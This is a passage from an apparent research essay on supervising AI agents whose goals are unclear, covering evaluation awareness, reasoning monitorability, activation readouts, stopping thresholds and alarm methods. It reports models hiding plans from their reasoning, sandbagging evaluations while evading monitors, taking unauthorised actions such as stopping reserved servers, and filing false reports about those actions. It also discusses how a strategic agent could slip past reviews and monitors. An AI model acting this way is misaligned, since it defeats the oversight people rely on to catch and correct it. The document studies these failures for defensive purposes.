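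Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they would think about it unprompted or act on it. Researchers study that by looking at what models write while they work. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming, and that the share of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of each of the six models examined, with AUROCs above 0.7.

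There is also some evidence that when models recognise a test, they change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether it was misaligned.

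Recognising a test doesn't always help a model deceive. Kovařík and colleagues describe a run in which Claude 3.7 learned that a high score in biology would prevent its release. In text that the evaluators could read, it planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that this was a test of its honesty and answered correctly.

### Can supervisors still rely on written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they act, and this text can reveal a wrong goal long before the divergence step *d*. An agent whose goal is the lowest bill, and which has no reason to hide it, might write at step 5 that it will clear out closed accounts once the old store is gone, even though its next 33 commands match those of an agent with the intended goal. But it may not form this plan until step 39.

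A strategic agent has a reason to keep its plan out of its written reasoning, so it matters how well models can control that reasoning. In March, Bishop (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that OpenAI had given 13 models simple instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and that the models usually failed to follow them. This seemed to show that written reasoning was hard to fake.

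By September the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. The trade publication Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model deliberately underperformed in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

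OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But in the standard evaluations, OpenAI also found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card reports "significantly lower" monitorability than for Sol at most output lengths, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

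OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan to wait until the old store is gone and then prune takes very little reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

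Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until nobody can follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

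### Reading activations when one fact decides

An agent doesn't choose its activations the way it chooses its words. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tests how early an agent's activations can predict that it will act without permission. The paper's benchmark, CAPE-Bench, has 24 kinds of task with simulated tools. Each task comes in two versions that differ only in one fact, which determines whether an important action is authorised.

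In one task, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and stopping one group of servers would achieve this. In the unauthorised version, when the agent looks up the servers' details, it reads that another team has reserved them for a customer demonstration and that nobody may stop them. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight model Muse Glimmer read this, wrote that it needed permission, and stopped the servers anyway.

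Fayyazi and colleagues tested four open-weight models, which took the unauthorised action after reading the deciding fact in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model. The researchers trained a linear readout, essentially a weighted sum of activations, to predict when the agent would take that action. They compared it with a classifier trained on the text the agent had read and written, and with a monitor, a separate language model that read the agent's reasoning but had no special training. The table shows each method's AUROC on new tasks.

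| When the prediction is made | Activations | Trained text classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.66 | 0.71 | – |
| One action before | 0.76 | 0.78 | – |
| At the decision, all comparisons | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| At the decision, against the same action when authorised | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| At the decision, against the agent's other actions | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

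Before the deciding fact appeared, predictions from activations were at chance, between 0.48 and 0.51. Just after it appeared, they were slightly better than those from both text methods. While the agent was working out its plan, the text classifier did as well as activations or better. At the decision, the three methods were about equal overall, but text was better for distinguishing an unauthorised action from the same action with permission, because the permission was written in the text.

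The readout's main advantage at that point is speed. It takes less than a tenth of a second per action, while the monitor takes 33 seconds. Its flags still need checking, because at the threshold the researchers chose, the readout flagged 7% to 14% of authorised important actions as well as 84% to 98% of violations. If 5% of important actions were unauthorised, only about one flag in three would be correct.

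Activations were more useful in predicting whether the agent would later lie about a violation, but only when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. With that instruction, the readout scored 0.81 and the reasoning monitor 0.65. Without it, the trained text classifier scored 0.76 and the readout 0.67.

The agents' own reports were a poor guide to what they had done. An agent that asks for permission to delete something may already have deleted it. In 1,081 cases where three of the models knowingly broke a rule, the reports were false 70% of the time when the agent had asked for permission after acting, and 8% of the time otherwise.

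### What the readout tracks

The readout responds to the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. Fayyazi and colleagues tried it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary actions, the readout flagged only 7% to 9% of the actions that followed an attacker's instructions. The agents had mistaken those instructions for the user's, so they believed they had permission.

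A new readout, trained on examples of these attacks, separated the attackers' actions from ordinary ones with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.98 in the two models tested. The activations therefore contained relevant information that the first readout did not detect, and finding it required examples of the attacks.

A readout trained on CAPE-Bench is not designed to detect a long-term goal. In the migration, it would probably flag neither the deletion of the old store, which the company asked for, nor the tidying of the new one, which an innocent agent believes is part of the job. It might flag the tidying at step 39 if a strategic agent believed that it had no right to prune, but the deletion would already be complete by then.

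Fayyazi and colleagues also prove that no monitor could have done better before the deciding fact appeared. A model's activations depend only on its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and the text it has processed. Until the deciding fact appears, both versions of a task produce the same text with the same probabilities, so neither the text nor the activations can reveal which version the model is working on.

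### Could activations reveal a goal long before *d*?

That proof covers one model in two situations. Goal ambiguity can also involve two models in the same situation, for example one that learned the intended goal and another that learned to minimise the bill. Their weights differ, so their activations can differ from the first step. Santos-Grueiro proposed using such differences as extra evidence.

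If two runs have the same weights and the same text so far, including any hidden reasoning, a readout can't tell them apart. Suppose an agent has read an ambiguous instruction and hasn't yet settled what to do about closed accounts. Whether it prunes them will depend on chance and on what it reads later. At step 20, a readout could at most estimate how likely the agent is to prune them. Researchers could check that estimate with Shen and colleagues' restart method.

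Researchers could test whether activations can separate settled goals by training 40 copies of one open-weight model on office tasks, 20 to preserve every record and 20 to minimise costs. They would then run every copy on the late-pruning migration and keep only runs in which a classifier given the commands up to step 38 cannot tell the groups apart. Finally, they would train a readout on half the copies from each group and test whether it can identify the goals of the remaining copies at steps 10, 20, 30 and 37.

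Several other explanations for a good score would need ruling out:

- The readout may recognise a side effect of the training, such as a writing style. Testing it on copies trained with different data, and on other pairs of goals such as speed and accuracy, would help to detect this.
- It may detect any intention to prune, including when the company has asked for it. Some runs should therefore use a company that wants closed accounts removed.
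- The agent may simply have written down its plan. A monitor reading the same reasoning would show whether the activations add anything.

The score at step 10 would also have to be high. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an agent has the wrong goal. Again assuming bell curves, a readout with an AUROC of 0.58 that flags 10% of agents with the intended goal would flag about 16% of those with the wrong one, so a flag would raise that chance only to about 8%. A readout that flagged 90% of agents with the wrong goal and 1% of those with the intended one would raise it to about 83%.

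Even a clear success would leave some doubt about strategic agents. A goal that researchers trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Fayyazi and colleagues also cite experiments in which models learned to evade monitors that read their activations, but they did not test their own readout against a model trained to do this.

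## When should a person stop an agent whose goal is still unclear?

A supervisor may have to decide whether step 38 goes ahead while there is still, say, a 2% chance that the agent has the wrong goal. The supervisor can decide without being certain, by weighing how likely the wrong goal is and how bad it would be to stop the agent wrongly or to let it continue wrongly. The same estimates can be used to work out how much a further check is worth.

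### The stopping threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the agent has the wrong goal. If the agent takes the irreversible step, the company gains *B* when the goal is the intended one and loses *L* when it is the wrong one. Stopping the agent is worth 0. Letting it continue is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* on average, so the company should stop it when

*q* > *B*/(*B* + *L*).

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 999, the threshold is 0.001, so a supervisor who is 99.8% sure that the agent has the intended goal should still stop it. The table shows the threshold for a migration worth 100 to the company.

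| Loss if an agent with the wrong goal continues | Stop if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 400 (someone can restore the records from a backup) | 20% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.99% |
| 99,900 | 0.1% |

An agent's good conduct affects this decision only by lowering *q*, the risk that its goal is wrong. In the earlier example, a clean record lowered that risk from 20% to about 6%, which is low enough to let the agent continue if the loss would be 1,000, but not if it would be 10,000.

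The formula compares averages, which suits a company that can absorb the loss. A company that the loss would bankrupt should set *L* higher than the price of the records.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a check before step 38 would reveal the agent's goal for certain. The company could then let the agent continue only if it has the intended goal, which is worth (1 − *q*)*B* on average. Without the check, the company can expect at best the larger of 0 and (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. The company should pay at most the difference for the check, which is the smaller of *qL* and (1 − *q*)*B*.

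With *q* = 0.02, *B* = 100 and *L* = 10,000, continuing is worth 98 − 200 = −102, so the company should stop the agent if it can't check. A perfect check is worth 98, because it would let the company keep the benefit in the 98% of cases where the agent has the intended goal. The company could spend up to that much on a check such as a rehearsal with a copy of the database.

Real checks make mistakes. If a check has a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, acting on its result is worth

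(1 − α)(1 − *q*)*B* − β*qL*.

With α = 5% and β = 10%, this comes to 93.1 − 20 = 73.1. With β = 50%, it comes to −6.9, so the company does better to stop the agent without checking. Even an agent that passed the check would have about a 1.06% chance of having the wrong goal, which is above the 0.99% threshold.

While two goals produce the same actions, any rule for reading the log has α + β = 1. The formula then becomes (1 − α)[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*], which is 1 − α times the value of letting every agent continue without the check. If that value is negative, it is better to stop every agent, and if it is positive, it is better to let them all continue. Observation that can't separate the goals therefore adds no value.

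Weak evidence can also be worthless. In the earlier example with optional size checks, a test on 200 steps with a 5% false alarm rate missed at least 85% of the agents with the wrong goal. Acting on that test here would be worth at most 93.1 − 170 = −76.9.

### When delay pays

Environmental economists have studied a similar decision. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in a paper from the same year, showed that an irreversible project has a hidden downside, because going ahead with it means giving up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value, or simply option value.

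Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it and decide again in a second period, when the benefits of both choices will be known. Development is permanent. The option value is

E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E is the average over what the planner might learn. The first term is the value of learning and then choosing, while the second is the value of choosing on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a planner who has learned more can still make the original choice.

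In the migration, keeping the old store is worth 0 and deleting it is worth either *B* or −*L*. The first term is then (1 − *q*)*B* and the second is the larger of 0 and (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*, so the option value equals the value of the perfect check. A delay that is certain to reveal the goal is therefore also worth 98, before subtracting what the delay costs. If an extra month of storage costs 30, the company gains 68 by waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) likewise distinguishes between the value of learning and the net value of preserving something while learning.

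Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. The OECD cost-benefit guide's chapter *Quasi-option value* likewise states that delaying gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Keeping the old store for 30 days is therefore worthwhile if the agent tidies the new store during that time and someone compares the two. If the agent has nothing to do until day 31, the company pays for a month of storage and then faces the same decision with the same *q*.

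Delay can also cause damage. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming. In the migration, new orders accumulate while the company decides.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some of the conclusions change when a project can be done in part. Deleting the old store in batches is such a project. If the agent starts pruning only after a deletion, deleting 2% of the tables produces evidence that waiting would not.

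### Where to put the reviews

A review can change the decision only if *q*, *B* or *L* has changed since the previous review. In the late-pruning migration, reviewing every five steps from step 5 to step 35 would produce the same answer seven times. If someone can hold step 38 before it runs, a single review at that point covers everything the earlier reviews would have covered. If reviewers see only completed steps, the last useful review must come early enough for a stop to reach the agent before the irreversible step.

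Earlier reviews are worthwhile where new evidence appears, such as just after step 12, when an agent might have skipped the rarely read tables. The start is a good time to settle anything the instruction leaves out, because agents in the clarification experiment sometimes made little use of a missing goal when they received it late.

The cost of the remaining work is another reason to check early. Suppose the migration will cost 60 in fees and staff time, whichever goal the agent has. Before it starts, the company should go ahead only if *q* is below (100 − 60)/10,100, or about 0.4%. By step 37, the company has spent nearly all of the 60, and the threshold has risen to almost 0.99%. A supervisor who puts *q* at 0.7% should therefore refuse to start the job, but should let it finish if it has already reached step 37, because the money already spent is gone either way and little cost remains.

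Stopping can also be worth less than 0. If half the applications write to the old store and half to the new one, halting the agent might cost 150 in repairs. The threshold then rises to (*B* + 150)/(*B* + *L*), or about 2.5%. At *q* = 2%, the company should let the agent continue even though it expects to lose 102, because stopping would lose 150. A perfect check at that point is worth 197, twice as much as before. Reviewing just before the applications start to switch would be better still, because stopping then loses nothing.

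The supervisor may also be unsure which step is irreversible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that step 20, which looks harmless, already does the damage under the wrong goal. A perfect check at step 38 comes too late in those cases, so its value falls from 98 to 78. A second perfect check before step 20 would recover the lost 20. In general, an extra check before a suspect step is worth about *qL* times the probability that the damage happens there, if the evidence exists by then.

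An easily missed drawback of adding reviews is that reviewers tire, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. If a reviewer approves every safe command and catches a share *r* of the dangerous ones, relying on that reviewer is worth 98 − 200(1 − *r*).

| Share of dangerous commands caught | Value of relying on the review |
|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests) | −92 |
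| 17% (the same testers early in a session) | −68 |
| 51% | 0 |
| 89% (the automatic check in the same experiment) | 76 |

A company that relies on approval clicks at the first two rates would do better not to run the agent. It can improve the odds by asking for fewer approvals and giving the reviewer more time at step 38.

### Agents that ask for help

The agent could decide when to ask for help, instead of a person deciding when to intervene. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks accumulate. An agent that runs a 0.1% risk at each of 5,000 steps has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

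Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks must therefore guess in most of them.

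Their positive result needs two conditions:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- What the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalisation.

The agent mostly follows a weighted set of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random to update the weights, and it also asks when its situation differs too much from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero. This holds even if the mentor makes mistakes, but matching a careless mentor doesn't make the agent safe, so Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe when the stakes are high.

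The share of steps that involve a question can shrink very slowly. If each situation is described by *n* numbers, the bound on questions over *T* steps grows as *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is 10% of steps when *n* = 1 and 72% when *n* = 10.

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the follow-up also requires good performance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. No agent can tell which is which without trying one or getting outside help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even if the agent can never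 start again. The mentor in the comparison starts from the same place as the agent, so an agent that ruins its prospects early doesn't meet the standard just by acting as well as it can afterward.

These guarantees tolerate one kind of ambiguity, in which two policies agree in every situation the mentor has shown but may differ in the next one. If that situation is unfamiliar, the agent asks the mentor, and if it is familiar, local generalisation limits the harm from a mistake. But a delete command is harmless when another copy exists and irreversible when it doesn't, so the assumption of local generalisation fails unless the agent's measure of similarity takes backups into account.

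The guarantees also assume that the agent runs the algorithm, and observational equivalence means a supervisor can't tell whether it does. A strategic agent could ask about everything except pruning. An agent seeking the lowest bill may not ask about closed accounts because it sees nothing unfamiliar about them, just as Trinh and Nguyen's CoinRun agents asked for help only after they had gone wrong.

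### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or stop the action. The AI and the human want the same outcome, but only the human knows how good the action would be. The AI does best to wait, because waiting has no downside and the human in effect always makes the right decision.

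That result assumes the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI writes code to delete files on someone's computer. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the shared payoff from running the code.

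| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human has only the computer's version to base a decision on. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The pair do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other code. The human can then infer the type of code from being asked, and the average rises to 1.75. So even an AI that wants exactly what the human wants can have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human.

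The problem here is that the AI asks for approval without sharing what it knows. If it can report which code it has written, the human can approve exactly the two good combinations, the average rises to 2, and the AI can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, an AI that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without losing anything. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the AI ask less often. This happens in a variant with three versions when the human sees the full version number instead of only its first digit. These results support showing a reviewer the whole command and its context at step 38.

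The assumption of a shared payoff matters most for goal ambiguity because it rules out a wrong goal from the start. The theorem describes when an AI that shares the human's payoff should defer, so it doesn't help a supervisor who can't tell whether the AI shares it. An agent seeking the lowest bill could defer at step 38, because it predicts that the company will approve, and then prune without asking. Garber and colleagues also assume that the human is rational, feedback is free and the game has only one round.

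### Alarms with a limited error rate

Sequential tests let a supervisor monitor a run as it unfolds, without the agent's cooperation, while limiting how often good runs are interrupted. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts from any program that scores an agent's steps. It uses labelled earlier runs to estimate how much more probable the scores so far would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds. This is a likelihood ratio, as in Bayes' rule.

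In successful runs, the true ratio averages 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often someone checks. An alarm that sounds when the ratio reaches 20 therefore interrupts at most 5% of successful runs. Because the estimated ratio contains errors, Sadhuka and colleagues instead set the alarm level using a separate set of successful runs and the highest value each one reached. To keep false alarms at or below 5% with 95% confidence, they need at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, their procedure never raises an alarm.

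When two goals are observationally equivalent, the false alarm guarantee still holds but is useless. If the scores have the same distribution under both goals, the true ratio stays at 1 and the alarm never sounds, so there are no false alarms but every wrong goal goes undetected. Sadhuka and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on such scores can beat guessing. They also point out that a user can limit missed failures instead, which makes more sense before an irreversible step. But when the goals are equivalent, this means stopping nearly every agent.

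*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, a method that learns which events warn of failure as well as when to raise an alarm. It searches for simple combinations of events, such as a repeated action followed by a tool error, that occur more persistently in failing runs. In a trial on coding tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed, missing 70% of failures, and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. It saved about 34% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

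Their monitor is also slow. With the published settings, each step that shows a warning sign multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and each step without one multiplies it by about 0.77. The alarm goes off only when the total reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps, so this monitor could not stop a 40-step migration. LeBet's guarantee depends on future runs resembling past ones of the same kind. If the learning stage finds no events that separate the two groups, the method never intervenes.

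The alarm level can change during a run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which covers how to monitor whether a system still satisfies a learned safety condition, allows a level that starts high and falls towards the end. For example, it could fall from 400 to 20 and still keep the total false alarm rate at 5%. A supervisor could lower the level as the agent approaches step 38, so that harmless oddities early in the job rarely cause a stop.

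An alarm doesn't have to stop the agent immediately. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that a single well-chosen threshold works well, but warns that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform. The paper suggests following an alarm with a more targeted safety check. A company can then save an expensive rehearsal for runs where *q* has risen enough to justify one.

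### Where *q* comes from

Every calculation above needs a value for *q*, but we can't estimate or refine *q* from the current run while the goals are equivalent. The estimate must come from earlier runs, tests, readings of the model's activations, or a judgement about the model's training.

Earlier runs are the most direct source for estimating *q* if someone followed them past the step where the goals diverge. *SafetyDrift* (2026) turns such records into a lookup table. At each step, a classifier sorts the agent's situation into one of a set of safety states, and the table gives the probability that an agent on this kind of task will commit a violation within a certain number of steps. Two agents that behave identically get the same figure, so the table can't be used to tell them apart, but that figure is the right value for *q* when nobody can tell them apart by other means.

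Establishing a low *q* this way takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the 0.99% threshold takes 302 earlier runs that all ended well, and a threshold of 0.1% takes 2,995. The runs also have to resemble the current one, because an agent that behaves well until it has access to something valuable could build up thousands of clean runs on databases of little value.

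A supervisor may not need a precise estimate of *q*. Suppose *q* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, with *B* = 100 and *L* = 10,000. That range includes the threshold, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether to stop the agent. But a perfect check is worth 10 at the bottom of the range, 95 at the top and more than 10 in between, so it is worth doing if it costs less than 10. If the same model will carry out 1,000 similar migrations with the same goal, one check can cover them all, and the company can justify spending far more on it.

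The company can also lower *L*. A protected backup that limits the loss to 400 raises the threshold to 20%, which is above the whole range from 0.1% to 5%, so the agent can continue even though nobody knows its goal. The backup has to be out of the agent's reach and outlast any pruning, or the loss is still 10,000.
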